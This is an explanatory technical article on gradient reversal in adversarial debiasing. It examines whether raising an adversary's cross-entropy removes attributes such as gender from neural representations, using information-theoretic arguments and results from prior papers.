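# Why maximising cross-entropy does not remove information: gradient inversion in adversarial debiasing and its alternatives

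## Removing an attribute from a representation with an adversary

Adversarial debiasing tries to train a neural network whose internal features carry no information about a chosen property of the input, such as the gender of the person in a photograph. Engineers attach a second classifier, the adversary, train it to predict that property from the features, and adjust the network to make the prediction worse. The usual version, gradient reversal (also called gradient inversion), does this by increasing the adversary's cross-entropy loss, which measures how badly its predicted probabilities fit the true answers. Researchers disagree about whether a higher loss means the information is gone.

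*Information Removal at the bottleneck in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) trained a standard image network only to predict whether the person in a photograph has blond hair. It used CelebA, a set of about 202,600 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each. The network predicted hair colour correctly 95.3% of the time on average over ten runs. A second classifier, given only the features just before the network's output, predicted gender correctly 84.3% of the time. When the task was to detect heavy makeup, gender accuracy was 92.9%, higher than the network's 90.6% accuracy on makeup itself. Even when the task was to detect eyeglasses, where one would expect little connection to gender, gender accuracy was 69.5%.

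The setup for removing gender has three parts. The encoder, which makes up most of the network, turns each photograph into a list of numbers, the representation Z. The task classifier takes Z and outputs the probability that the person has blond hair. The adversary also takes Z and outputs a probability for each value of the protected attribute S, here "woman" and "man". After training, engineers discard only the adversary.

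Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, say that an attribute has leaked if some classifier can learn to predict it from the representation with better than chance accuracy, and that it is guarded if none can. This definition covers every classifier, not just the adversary, so they measure leakage by training a new classifier on the representation after freezing the encoder.

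### Reasons for removing an attribute

One reason to remove an attribute is privacy. A hospital that uses a language model to summarise patient notes may keep the model's internal vectors for search or auditing, and the people who handle the vectors may have no right to see the notes. Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, tested whether classifiers could recover a patient's recorded race from such vectors. They attached a gradient-reversal adversary to one vector, the model's state at the last token of the prompt. Fresh classifiers then did little better on that vector than 20%, the accuracy of guessing among five equally common groups. The classifiers did substantially better on a vector the adversary had not targeted, the average of the same model's states over the whole prompt. Removal applies to a particular Z, so it has to be repeated if a different one is stored.

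Leaving gender out of the input is not enough to prevent discrimination in hiring or lending, because any other variable that depends on gender still carries information about it (Edwards and Storkey, 2015, *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*). *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys, 2026) measured this leakage using synthetic CVs and nine off-the-shelf text-embedding models. A classifier given embeddings of the original biographies plus the structured CV data identified gender with 96.9% to 99.5% accuracy, depending on the model. With names, pronouns and titles removed, its accuracy was still 74.5% to 80.2%. If Z held no information about gender, any score that a later classifier computed from Z would have the same distribution for men and women. There is also some legal pressure, since the EU AI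 Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk and requires bias mitigation.

The third motive is to stop networks from relying on shortcuts, rather than to protect anyone. Shortcuts are cues that go with the right answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) treats these spurious correlations as the root of the bias it sets out to remove. *Attention IoU* (Serianni, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) notes that blond hair correlates with the label "not male" in CelebA, so a hair-colour model may draw on the eyes, nose and mouth as well as the hair. Such a model would presumably do worse on blond men. The same paper measured a failure of this kind with Waterbirds, an artificial dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst-served combination of bird and background was 81%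 when the background matched the bird in half of the training images, and 21% when it matched in all of them.

### One step of gradient reversal

Take one batch of face photographs. The encoder computes Z for each, the task classifier outputs its probabilities for hair colour, and the adversary outputs its probabilities for gender. Comparison with the true labels gives two losses, $L_{task}$ and $L_{adv}$. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, then computes the gradient of each loss, which records how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. Write $\theta_e$, $\theta_t$ and $\theta_a$ for the parameters of the encoder, task classifier and adversary, and $\mu$ for the step size. In the form that Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, gave the method, the updates are

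$$\theta_t \leftarrow \theta_t - \mu\,\frac{\partial L_{task}}{\partial \theta_t}$$

$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a - \mu\,\frac{\partial L_{adv}}{\partial \theta_a}$$

$$\theta_e \leftarrow \theta_e - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{task}}{\partial \theta_e} - \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{adv}}{\partial \theta_e}\right)$$

Both classifiers are trained by gradient descent on their own losses. The encoder descends the gradient of the hair-colour loss and ascends the gradient of the adversary's loss, with the positive number $\lambda$ setting the weight of the ascent. If the last minus sign were a plus, training would make gender easier to predict from Z.

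A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary implements the minus sign. It leaves Z unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the adversary's gradient by $-\lambda$ in the backward pass, before the gradient reaches the encoder. The layer has no trainable parameters, and it lets standard software run all three updates as a single ordinary training step.

Suppose that the adversary is a logistic classifier with weights $w$, and that it gives "woman" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a woman. Its loss is $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105. The gradient of that loss with respect to Z is $-(1-0.9)\,w$, so ordinary training would push Z in the direction of $w$ and make the adversary more confident in "woman". Gradient reversal pushes Z the opposite way, by an amount proportional to $0.1\lambda$. For a photograph of a man, the push has the other sign. The same step also changes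 the adversary's weights, but the push on Z always depends on the weights from before that change.

Papers differ in where they place $\lambda$. In Ganin and Lempitsky's updates, it scales only the gradient that goes to the encoder. The longer journal version, *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), also multiplies the adversary's own step by $\lambda$, and Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys get the same effect by putting $\lambda$ in front of the adversary's loss. When $\lambda$ scales both updates, a small value under plain gradient descent weakens the adversarial gradient to the encoder and also slows the adversary's learning.

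Ganin and Lempitsky designed the method for domain adaptation, where a network has labels for one kind of image, such as computer-generated images, and must work on another kind without labels. Their S was the kind of image. Edwards and Storkey named that line of work as their inspiration when they used an adversary for fairness and for removing private text from images. *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) then applied the reversal layer itself to fairness, with predicting income as the task and gender as the attribute.

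The method is still in regular use. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) adds a gradient reversal layer to models for tabular data. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, treats the method as the basic adversarial approach in speech but warns that a plain version does not always help. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) covers an unrelated attack, also called gradient inversion, that reconstructs people's private data from the gradients their devices share during joint training.

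### What the adversary's loss measures

Four quantities are enough to define precisely what it means for the encoder to remove information about gender. Suppose that half the photographs show women and half show men.

Entropy is the uncertainty about S before anyone looks at the representation:

$$H(S) = -\sum_s p(s)\log p(s)$$

The entropy of an attribute with two equally likely values is 1 bit, or 0.693 nats in the natural logarithms that most machine-learning software uses. This is the maximum for an attribute with two values.

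Conditional entropy, $H(S|Z)$, is the average uncertainty about S that remains once Z is known. It is the entropy of the true probabilities $p(s|z)$ for each value of Z, averaged over the photographs. If Z always indicates one gender or the other with 90% probability, $H(S|Z)$ is $-0.9\log 0.9 - 0.1\log 0.1$, or 0.325 nats.

Mutual information is the difference between the two:

$$I(Z;S) = H(S) - H(S|Z)$$

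In the example, the mutual information between $Z$ and $S$ is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368 nats, a little over half a bit. Full removal means reducing it to zero, which happens only when $Z$ and $S$ are independent. $H(S)$ depends only on the photographs, so the encoder can lower the mutual information only by raising $H(S|Z)$.

None of these quantities mentions the adversary. Cross-entropy does. The adversary outputs its own probabilities $q(s|z)$, which may differ from the true ones, and its cross-entropy is the average of $-\log q(s|z)$ at the true gender. Since $-\log q$ equals $-\log p$ plus $\log(p/q)$, averaging over the data splits the loss in two:

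$$\text{adversary's cross-entropy} = H(S|Z) + \text{average } KL\big(p(\cdot|z)\,\|\,q(\cdot|z)\big)$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the adversary's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, use this split to estimate how much grammatical information a language model's features contain. *Breaking Free from MMI* (2025) describes the case that matters most for gradient reversal, where the predictor is perfectly trained. The divergence is then zero, so the lowest cross-entropy any predictor can reach is exactly $H(S|Z)$.

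A few numbers show how loosely the loss and the information can be connected. All losses and information values are in nats.

| How surely Z points to one gender | Adversary's probability for that gender | Cross-entropy | H(S\|Z) | KL divergence | I(Z;S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.368 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 2.083 | 0.325 | 1.758 | 0.368 |
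| 50% (no information) | 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |

If the representation Z predicts gender with 90% accuracy, the adversary's loss can rise from 0.325 to 2.083 nats without any change in what Z contains. The whole increase is divergence between the adversary's predicted probabilities and the true probabilities of gender given Z. An adversary that always predicts 50–50 has a loss of 0.693 nats whether Z contains 0.368 nats of information about gender or none.

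Because the divergence cannot be negative, $H(S)$ minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the mutual information, as Pimentel and colleagues note. A loss below 0.693 therefore proves that Z still contains information about gender, but at 0.693 or more the bound is zero or below, so Z could contain any amount of that information or none. Above 0.693, some of the loss must be divergence, since $H(S|Z)$ cannot exceed $H(S)$. An adversary with a loss of 2 is doing worse than one that ignores Z and always predicts 50–50.

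Gradient reversal trains the encoder to increase the adversary's cross-entropy, which is the sum of $H(S|Z)$ and the divergence between the true distribution of gender given $Z$ and the adversary's prediction. The encoder can do this by discarding gender, which increases $H(S|Z)$, or by changing its features so that the adversary's current weights predict gender badly, which increases the divergence and can leave $H(S|Z)$ unchanged. Critics of the method say that training can therefore end with a representation that still encodes gender and an adversary that fails to predict it. Defenders reply that the divergence is zero for an optimal adversary, so the encoder can only increase $H(S|Z)$.

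## The case that raising the loss only hides the attribute

Suppose the adversary labels every woman in a set of photographs a man and every man a woman. Its accuracy is zero and its loss is high, so the encoder has raised the loss as gradient reversal trains it to. But anyone who notices the pattern can swap the two labels and identify gender perfectly.

*Information Removal at the bottleneck in Deep Neural Networks* argues that, with two classes, an encoder that fully succeeds in maximising the adversary's cross-entropy leaves an adversary that always predicts the wrong class, and that these predictions have the maximum possible mutual information with the attribute. The paper therefore rejects higher cross-entropy as a substitute for its own loss, which lowers an estimate of mutual information. Its warning is meant for people who use debiasing methods to keep an attribute private.

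Two earlier papers raised the same problem. Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti (2018), in *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training*, pointed out that a classifier can be confidently wrong only if the encoder's outputs for the two classes are separate. Once the encoder stops changing, the classifier can recover by reversing its answers. Delobelle, Temple and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Adversaries*, wrote that because the encoder and the adversary move in opposite directions on the same loss, their layers can end up mismatched, with the encoder still learning to predict the protected attribute. They present this as the worst case, and their method keeps the reversal layer and adds training examples.

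Engineers still use the objective that these papers criticise. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) trains a text encoder to maximise a demographic adversary's prediction error and describes the resulting representations as demographically invariant, although the critics dispute that this training makes them so.

### How much an always-wrong adversary reveals

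Write $\hat S$ for the class that the adversary thinks most likely, and suppose that the attribute has $C$ equally common classes, so that $H(S) = \log C$. If the adversary is always wrong, its answer rules out one class and leaves $C-1$. When its errors spread evenly over the wrong classes, the remaining classes are equally likely, and the leak is

$$I(\hat S;S) = \log C - \log(C-1)$$

No always-wrong adversary can reveal less than this, because the uniform distribution has the highest entropy of any distribution over $C-1$ classes. If each true class has its own fixed wrong answer, looking up the class for each answer recovers the attribute every time, and the leak is the full $\log C$. The table gives both figures in bits.

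| Number of classes | Errors spread evenly | Each class has its own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.585 | 1.585 |
| 10 | 0.152 | 3.322 |
| 30 | 0.049 | 4.907 |

The two columns agree only for two classes, where there is just one wrong answer. With ten classes, an always-wrong adversary might reveal less than 5% of the information about the attribute, or all of it. Many patterns fall in between. Suppose there are three classes, and the adversary answers 3 for class 1 and 1 for classes 2 and 3. An answer of 3 then identifies the class, while an answer of 1 leaves two possibilities, so the leak is 0.918 bits.

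The two-class argument also holds for an adversary that is wrong only some of the time, because the information in its answers depends on how far its error rate is from 50%, in either direction. If it is wrong about 90% of women and 90% of men, its answers carry 0.531 bits, the same as if it were right about 90% of each. If it is wrong about 60% of each, they carry only 0.029 bits.

These figures measure what the adversary's answers reveal, and Z must hold at least as much. The reason is the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory: no computation on Z can produce information about S that Z lacks. Since the adversary computes $\hat S$ from Z alone, the information in Z splits into two parts:

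$$I(Z;S) = I(\hat S;S) + I(Z;S\,|\,\hat S)$$

The last term is the information Z provides about S beyond the adversary's prediction $\hat S$. It cannot be negative, so $I(Z;S)$ is at least $I(\hat S;S)$. If the adversary always predicts the wrong class for a balanced two-class attribute, Z contains the full one bit of information about S.

A high loss is weaker evidence that the attribute is still encoded than a consistent pattern of errors is. An adversary that gives "woman" a probability of 0.982 for every photograph has a loss of 0.018 nats on each woman and 4.02 on each man, which averages 2.02 over equal numbers of each. Its output is the same for every photograph, so it can't be used to tell women from men.

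The encoder could raise that loss further, to an average of 4.02 nats, by arranging Z so that the adversary assigned probability 0.982 to the wrong gender every time. To do this, it would have to move the representations of women one way and those of men the other, so Z would have to depend on gender. When the adversary stays fixed, an encoder can therefore often raise the loss more by keeping gender in Z and misplacing it than by deleting it. This seems more important than the swapped answers themselves, since it explains why training would push the encoder towards them.

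### A test with frozen encoders

Pittaluga and colleagues tested how much accuracy a classifier can regain once the encoder has finished training. Using photographs of places, they trained one encoder to hide whether an image showed an army base while keeping airport terminals recognisable, and a second encoder to do the reverse. Half the images in each task belonged to the category being classified, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They then froze each encoder and trained new classifiers on its outputs until accuracy stopped improving.

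During adversarial training, the adversary identified the hidden category correctly 51.1% of the time for army bases and 50.1% for airport terminals. The fresh classifiers reached 84.3% and 84.5% on test images. On the original photographs, the same kind of classifier scored 98.3% and 96.7%. An accuracy of 84.3% on a balanced two-class attribute implies that the encoder's output held at least 0.37 bits about it, which was almost undetectable from the adversary's final score.

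The experiment is limited evidence about gradient reversal for two reasons. First, the encoder minimised the cross-entropy computed with the incorrect label, a loss common in generative adversarial networks, instead of maximising the adversary's cross-entropy. Like gradient reversal, this loss rewards confident errors. Second, the adversary's accuracy was close to chance rather than zero, so although the attribute survived training, the adversary did not make the consistent errors that the two-class argument describes. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) used gradient reversal itself and also recovered attributes with a classifier trained afterwards.

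### Three classes and the blind spot in the loss

Roy and Boddeti (2019), in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, make an argument that does not require the adversary to be always wrong. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability that the adversary gives to the true class, and ignores how it divides the rest. Suppose that class 1 is the true class, and compare these two outputs:

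$$(0.33,\ 0.17,\ 0.5) \qquad\text{and}\qquad (0.33,\ 0.33,\ 0.33)$$

Both outputs give class 1 the same probability, so both have a cross-entropy of about 1.11 nats. The first has an entropy of about 1.01 nats because it gives class 3 a higher probability than class 2. The second is close to uniform, with an entropy of about 1.10 nats. Roy and Boddeti conclude that the first is more informative and that a loss which scores the two equally is the wrong one for preventing leakage. They say that an encoder that only lowers the probability of the true class becomes "more certain about the other labels". They propose raising the entropy of the adversary's output instead. *Learning Private Representations through Entropy-based Adversarial Training* (Klein and Nabi, 2025) still lists raising the adversary's loss and raising its output entropy as the two main strategies.

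The example is less damaging than it looks because it compares the loss on a single photograph, while training uses the average over many. Suppose the adversary's probabilities are accurate, so that of the photographs that receive the first output, 33% belong to class 1, 17% to class 2 and 50% to class 3. The average cross-entropy over those photographs is then 1.01 nats, which equals the entropy of the output. For photographs that receive the even output, it is 1.10 nats. An encoder that maximises the average loss would therefore produce the even output, as Roy and Boddeti want.

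If the adversary's probabilities are inaccurate, the average loss can rank the two outputs wrongly, but the entropy of an inaccurate output is not a reliable measure of what Z contains either. Roy and Boddeti limit their argument to training that has not reached equilibrium, the state in which neither side can do better by changing alone. They add that in practice training may never reach it.

### How the reversed gradient favours confident errors

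The gradient itself shows how an encoder could drift towards such outputs. A classifier first computes one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function then exponentiates the scores and rescales them to add up to one. Write $a_k$ for the logit of class $k$ and $q_k$ for its probability. The loss on one photograph is

$$L_{adv} = -\log q_{true} = \log\sum_j e^{a_j} - a_{true}$$

Differentiating this, as *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) does step by step, gives $q_k - 1$ for the true class and $q_k$ for every other class. Gradient reversal moves each logit along its derivative:

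$$\text{push on } a_{true} = -(1-q_{true}), \qquad \text{push on each wrong } a_k = +q_k$$

Raising the loss lowers the true class's logit by one minus the probability the adversary gives that class, and raises each wrong class's logit by that class's current probability. The most probable wrong class therefore gains the most.

Suppose class 1 is the true class and gradient ascent on the cross-entropy acts directly on the logits, with a step size of 1. Roy and Boddeti's output probabilities are $(0.33, 0.17, 0.5)$. The first step changes the logits by $-0.67$, $+0.17$ and $+0.5$, which gives probabilities of $(0.14, 0.17, 0.69)$ and lowers the entropy from 1.01 to 0.83 nats. A second step gives $(0.04, 0.12, 0.84)$. Class 3 has then gained everything that class 1 lost and some of class 2's probability, although the loss depends only on class 1's probability.

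Raising the loss moves the adversary's prediction away from an even split. From one third each, a single step produces about $(0.16, 0.42, 0.42)$, and the entropy drops from 1.10 to 1.02 nats. The adversary now gives the correct class for this photograph a lower probability than either of the others.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), a study of training language models on human preferences, reproduced this concentration in a minimal softmax classifier. Lowering the probability of an answer that was already unlikely shifted probability to the answer that was already most likely. The effect comes from softmax and does not need a large network.

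A real encoder cannot adjust the logits one by one, since it can only move Z. If the adversary's last layer is linear, with a weight vector $w_k$ for each class, and acts directly on Z, the push on Z is

$$-(1-q_{true})\,w_{true} + \sum_{k\neq true} q_k\,w_k$$

This moves Z away from the true class's weight vector and towards the others, mostly towards the wrong class to which the adversary currently gives the highest probability. The scores of classes with similar weight vectors rise or fall together, so the worked numbers are exact only if the vectors are perpendicular and of equal length (here, length 1). Even otherwise, if an attribute has many classes and the adversary usually confuses class 1 with class 3, the push will tend to concentrate class 1's errors on class 3, which reveals more than spreading them evenly. With ten classes, the leak might then be closer to 3.32 bits than to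 0.152, unless the errors from several classes gather on the same wrong answer.

### No upper limit

With two classes, the gradients on the true and wrong logits are equal and opposite, so it is enough to follow the true logit. The last column of the table shows the incorrect-label loss from Pittaluga and colleagues' experiment for comparison.

| Probability of the true class | Adversary's loss (nats) | Push on the true logit, gradient reversal | Push on the true logit, incorrect-label loss |
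|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | −0.01 | −0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.605 | −0.99 | −0.01 |

Gradient reversal pushes weakly when the adversary is confident and right, which is when Z most clearly reveals the attribute. The push is at half strength when the adversary is at 50–50 and approaches full strength as it becomes confidently wrong. Suppose that, in a batch of ten photographs, the adversary assigns the true gender a probability of 0.99 for nine and 0.01 for the tenth. The nine contribute a total push of 0.09 and the tenth contributes 0.99, so about 92% of the total comes from the one photograph the adversary gets wrong. The incorrect-label loss instead pushes hardest when the adversary is confidently right and weakens as it becomes confidently wrong. Neither loss stops pushing at an even split, which fits Pittaluga and colleagues' complaint about both.

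Since $-\log q$ grows without limit as $q$ approaches zero, the encoder can always raise the loss a little more. Researchers have studied the same problem closely in unlearning, which tries to make a trained language model forget particular texts. The simplest method raises the model's cross-entropy on those texts. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) observes that this objective has no upper limit, and that the model can increase it either by lowering the true word's logit or by raising the others. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) adds that the objective has no stationary point, because the gradient on the true word's logit stays close to 1 in magnitude as the word's probability vanishes. In its experiments, the method drove the model's general usefulness score to zero and turned its output into noise. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that the weights and gradients of a network trained this way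 can grow without bound.

These unlearning results apply only partly to gradient reversal, where the adversary and the main task both counteract the encoder's updates to raise the loss. Unlearning trains the whole model to raise the loss, with no opposing objective.

Feutry, Piantanida and colleagues (2018) provide closer evidence in *Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks*. They wanted to hide people's identities, including those of 30 people who had written digits by hand. Their first experiments used an objective similar to Ganin and Lempitsky's, but training was unstable, and the encoder achieved a poor balance between hiding identity and keeping the main task accurate. They attribute this to the lack of a limit on the loss, which they say can lead to very large gradients. The gradient at any single logit never exceeds 1 in magnitude, but it is multiplied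 by the adversary's weights before it reaches Z, so it can become large if the weights do.

Feutry and colleagues also saw no point in making the adversary worse than a random guess. For 30 equally common writers, a random guess has a loss of 3.40 nats. They changed the encoder's objective so that it lowers the adversary's loss whenever that loss exceeds the random-guess level. They also changed the training schedule, so the improvement they report cannot be attributed to the new objective alone.

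### The premise about the adversary

These calculations hold the adversary fixed while the encoder changes, but in training the adversary keeps learning from the true labels. A two-class logistic adversary that gives the true gender a probability of 0.01 for every photograph could give it 0.99 by reversing the signs of its weights and bias, and its loss would fall from 4.605 to 0.010 nats. Its own gradient points in that direction, and on the true logit it has the same size as the encoder's push, 0.99, with the opposite sign.

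*Information Removal at the bottleneck in Deep Neural Networks* makes its claim about the always-wrong classifier "under the assumption that the training is completed with success", meaning success for the encoder. This is a large assumption, because an always-wrong adversary is as far as possible from its best response. The two-class argument holds only if the adversary does not relearn the flipped labels while the encoder is still training.

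## The case that it works against the best possible adversary

Defenders of gradient reversal assume that the adversary relearns to predict the true labels after every change to the encoder. If the encoder only swaps how it represents the labels, the adversary learns the new mapping and its loss falls again. The encoder can therefore keep the adversary's loss high only by removing information.

Xie, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning*, describe training as a game. The encoder moves first, and the adversary answers with the lowest loss it can reach. Leaving the main task aside, the encoder looks for

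$$\max_{\theta_e}\ \min_{\theta_a}\ L_{adv}(\theta_e,\theta_a)$$

The critics' calculations instead gave the encoder the last move.

### The lowest loss an adversary can reach

Fix the encoder and take all the photographs that share one representation $z$. Let $p_s$ be the share of them that belong to class $s$, and $q_s$ the probability that the adversary gives to that class. The adversary's average loss on these photographs is $-\sum_s p_s \log q_s$, and it may choose any probabilities that add up to one. To find the best choice, Xie and colleagues add a multiplier $\nu$ for that constraint and set the derivative for each class to zero:

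$$-\frac{p_s}{q_s} + \nu = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad q_s = \frac{p_s}{\nu}$$

Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so $\nu = 1$ and $q_s = p_s$. This is a minimum because the loss is convex in $q$. The best adversary therefore outputs the true share of each class, and its loss is the entropy of those shares. Averaging over all values of Z gives

$$\min_{\theta_a} L_{adv} = H(S|Z)$$

Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, supply the last step, although their paper recommends a different method. Mutual information is $H(S) - H(S|Z)$, so

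$$I(Z;S) = H(S) - \min_{\theta_a} L_{adv}$$

Since $H(S)$ is constant, each nat the encoder adds to the adversary's lowest possible loss removes one nat of information about the attribute. Suppose Z at first indicates a person's gender with 90% probability, and the encoder reduces this to 60%. The lowest possible loss rises from 0.325 to 0.673 nats, and the mutual information falls from 0.368 to 0.020.

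When the main task is included and its classifier is the best possible, the encoder minimises $H(Y|Z) - \lambda H(S|Z)$, where $Y$ is the task label. Both terms can reach their best values together if the attribute is irrelevant to the task, but they conflict if the attribute and the label are linked. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, had already proved a similar result for an adversary that reads the task classifier's output instead of $Z$. If training reaches the lowest conceivable value of the combined objective, the classifier is as accurate as possible and its output is independent of the attribute. *FairITR* (2026), which learns rules for choosing treatments for individuals, gives a similar proof that its decisions are independent of the sensitive attribute at the global optimum of adversarial training.

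### Why the always-wrong adversary is not a best response

*CutClean* (Magliolo, Pastore and colleagues, 2026) repeats the objection from *Information Removal at the bottleneck in Deep Neural Networks* that the encoder can keep the attribute in Z and leave the adversary confidently wrong.

A best-response adversary never behaves this way, because it outputs the true class shares for each $z$. The largest of $C$ shares is at least $1/C$, so the class it ranks first is correct at least $1/C$ of the time, or at least half the time when there are two classes.

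With two classes, a confidently wrong adversary can cut its loss to almost zero by swapping its outputs. With ten classes, a swap may not work, but an adversary that is always wrong can assign zero probability to the class it would have predicted and one ninth to each of the others. Its loss is then $\log 9$, or 2.197 nats, which is lower than the 2.303 nats it would get without using Z.

The training procedure in *CutClean* also works against the outcome the paper warns about, a confidently wrong adversary. For every batch, Magliolo and colleagues first update their adversaries to reduce cross-entropy, with the encoder fixed, and then update the encoder. Each adversary update pushes a confidently wrong adversary back towards the true labels. Such an adversary could appear for a while if the encoder changed faster than the adversary learned, but training could not converge to that state.

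Engineers can also avoid being misled by swapped labels by monitoring the attacker's advantage instead of its accuracy. *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2019) defines advantage as the absolute difference between two rates, which here are how often the attacker answers "woman" for women and how often it does so for men. The advantage is 1 if the attacker is always right or always wrong, and 0 if its answers are unrelated to gender. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) similarly treats predicting the attribute and predicting its opposite as equally strong attacks.

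### A ceiling on the loss

A best-response adversary never has a loss above $H(S)$, because it could get exactly $H(S)$ by ignoring Z and always outputting the class frequencies. Engineers can therefore compare the adversary's average loss with $H(S)$, which is about 0.693 nats if the attribute has two equally common values. If the loss is higher, the adversary is not a best response to the current encoder, and its high loss is not evidence that the encoder has removed anything.

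The ceiling is lower for unequal classes. Zhao and colleagues count 30,527 records of one gender and 14,695 of the other in Adult, a census dataset often used in fairness research, so $H(S)$ is 0.631 nats. An adversary with a loss of 0.66 would pass the test for balanced classes, but on Adult it does worse than a constant guess.

A loss at or below the ceiling does not show that the adversary is at its best. It is more informative to compare the adversary's actual loss with the loss it would have if the labels were drawn at random in proportion to the class frequencies. Feutry and colleagues train their encoder to shrink the difference between the two. For the adversary that gives "woman" a probability of 0.982 for every photograph, both losses are 2.02 nats, so the difference is zero. For an adversary that gives 0.982 to the wrong gender every time, the actual loss is 4.02 nats and the random-label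 loss is still 2.02. Both adversaries' actual losses are above the ceiling, but only the second adversary's output reveals gender.

### Cross-entropy and entropy at the best response

For a given $z$, the adversary's cross-entropy and the output entropy that Roy and Boddeti propose to raise instead are

$$\text{cross-entropy} = -\sum_s p_s\log q_s, \qquad \text{output entropy} = -\sum_s q_s\log q_s$$

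The adversary's cross-entropy and the entropy of its predictions differ only in the weights on the logarithms, which are the true probabilities $p_s$ in the first and the adversary's own probabilities $q_s$ in the second. At the adversary's best response, $q_s = p_s$, so both average to $H(S|Z)$. An encoder that maximises either one is then maximising $H(S|Z)$.

Roy and Boddeti prove that the optimal adversary outputs the true probabilities, yet they still contrast the two objectives using this adversary. The difference they describe holds for single photographs but disappears in the average over photographs, unless the adversary is suboptimal.

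The table shows how the two quantities diverge in that case. Z indicates gender with 90% probability throughout, and all values except the probabilities are in nats.

| Adversary's probability for the indicated gender | Cross-entropy | Output entropy | H(S\|Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.470 | 0.056 | 0.325 |
| 0.9 (best response) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| 0.6 | 0.551 | 0.673 | 0.325 |
| 0.1 | 2.083 | 0.325 | 0.325 |

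Cross-entropy is never below $H(S|Z)$, while output entropy can be above or below it. Swapping the labels, as in the last row, raises cross-entropy sharply but leaves output entropy unchanged, so maximising output entropy does not reward the encoder for causing the swap.

### The gradient from a frozen adversary

Gradient reversal computes the encoder's gradient with the adversary's weights held fixed. The adversary will change its weights in response, so one might expect the gradient to be wrong. At the best response, it is exactly right. Write $\theta_a^*(\theta_e)$ for the weights of the best-response adversary. By the chain rule,

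$$\frac{d}{d\theta_e}L_{adv}\big(\theta_e,\theta_a^*(\theta_e)\big) = \frac{\partial L_{adv}}{\partial\theta_e} + \frac{\partial L_{adv}}{\partial\theta_a}\,\frac{d\theta_a^*}{d\theta_e}$$

The left side is the gradient of $H(S|Z)$. The last term is zero because $\theta_a^*$ minimises $L_{adv}$, and the loss is flat in every direction at its minimum. This leaves $\partial L_{adv}/\partial\theta_e$, the gradient that the reversal layer reverses. Economists call this result the envelope theorem, and optimisation researchers call it Danskin's theorem. It requires a unique best response. If several adversaries tie for the lowest loss, that loss can have a kink as a function of the encoder's weights, where no single gradient exists.

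The argument fails for output entropy because the adversary's weights minimise its cross-entropy, not its output entropy. The gradient of output entropy with respect to those weights is therefore generally not zero, and the last term does not vanish. So raising the entropy of a frozen adversary does not, in general, follow the gradient of $H(S|Z)$, even though the adversary's output entropy equals $H(S|Z)$.

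Suppose the encoder gives each photograph one of two codes, and the code matches the person's gender for 90% of women and 90% of men. The best-response adversary assigns a probability of 0.9 to the gender the code indicates. Now suppose the encoder moves 1% of the photographs of each gender from the matching code to the other one.

- With the adversary frozen, its cross-entropy rises by 0.0220 nats.
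- After the adversary retrains, the rise is 0.0214 nats, which is the true change in $H(S|Z)$. For smaller steps, the two figures agree even more closely.
- The frozen adversary's output entropy does not change at all, because it is equally confident about both codes.

This is an extreme case. Most encoders produce continuous features, and with these, raising the entropy moves photographs towards the region where the adversary is undecided, which often mixes the classes. But the step can differ in size and direction from one that follows the gradient of $H(S|Z)$.

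*Minimax Filter* (Hamm, 2016) uses an algorithm based on Danskin's theorem. In each round, it trains the adversary and the task classifier as close to their minimum loss as it can, then computes the encoder's gradient with both fixed. Hamm used logistic classifiers with a small penalty on large weights, which guarantees a unique best response. On face photographs, a logistic classifier identified gender with 90% accuracy from the original features. Its accuracy fell to almost 50%, the chance level, when it used the output of a linear encoder trained this way. The test set had only 100 photographs, and the classifier was of the same type as the adversary, so the result is little evidence of how well the encoder would resist stronger attackers.

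Even an exact gradient may not lead to the best encoder. Hamm points out that even with a linear encoder and a linear adversary, the game lacks the convex–concave structure that would make a global solution easy to find.

### A minimum error rate for attackers

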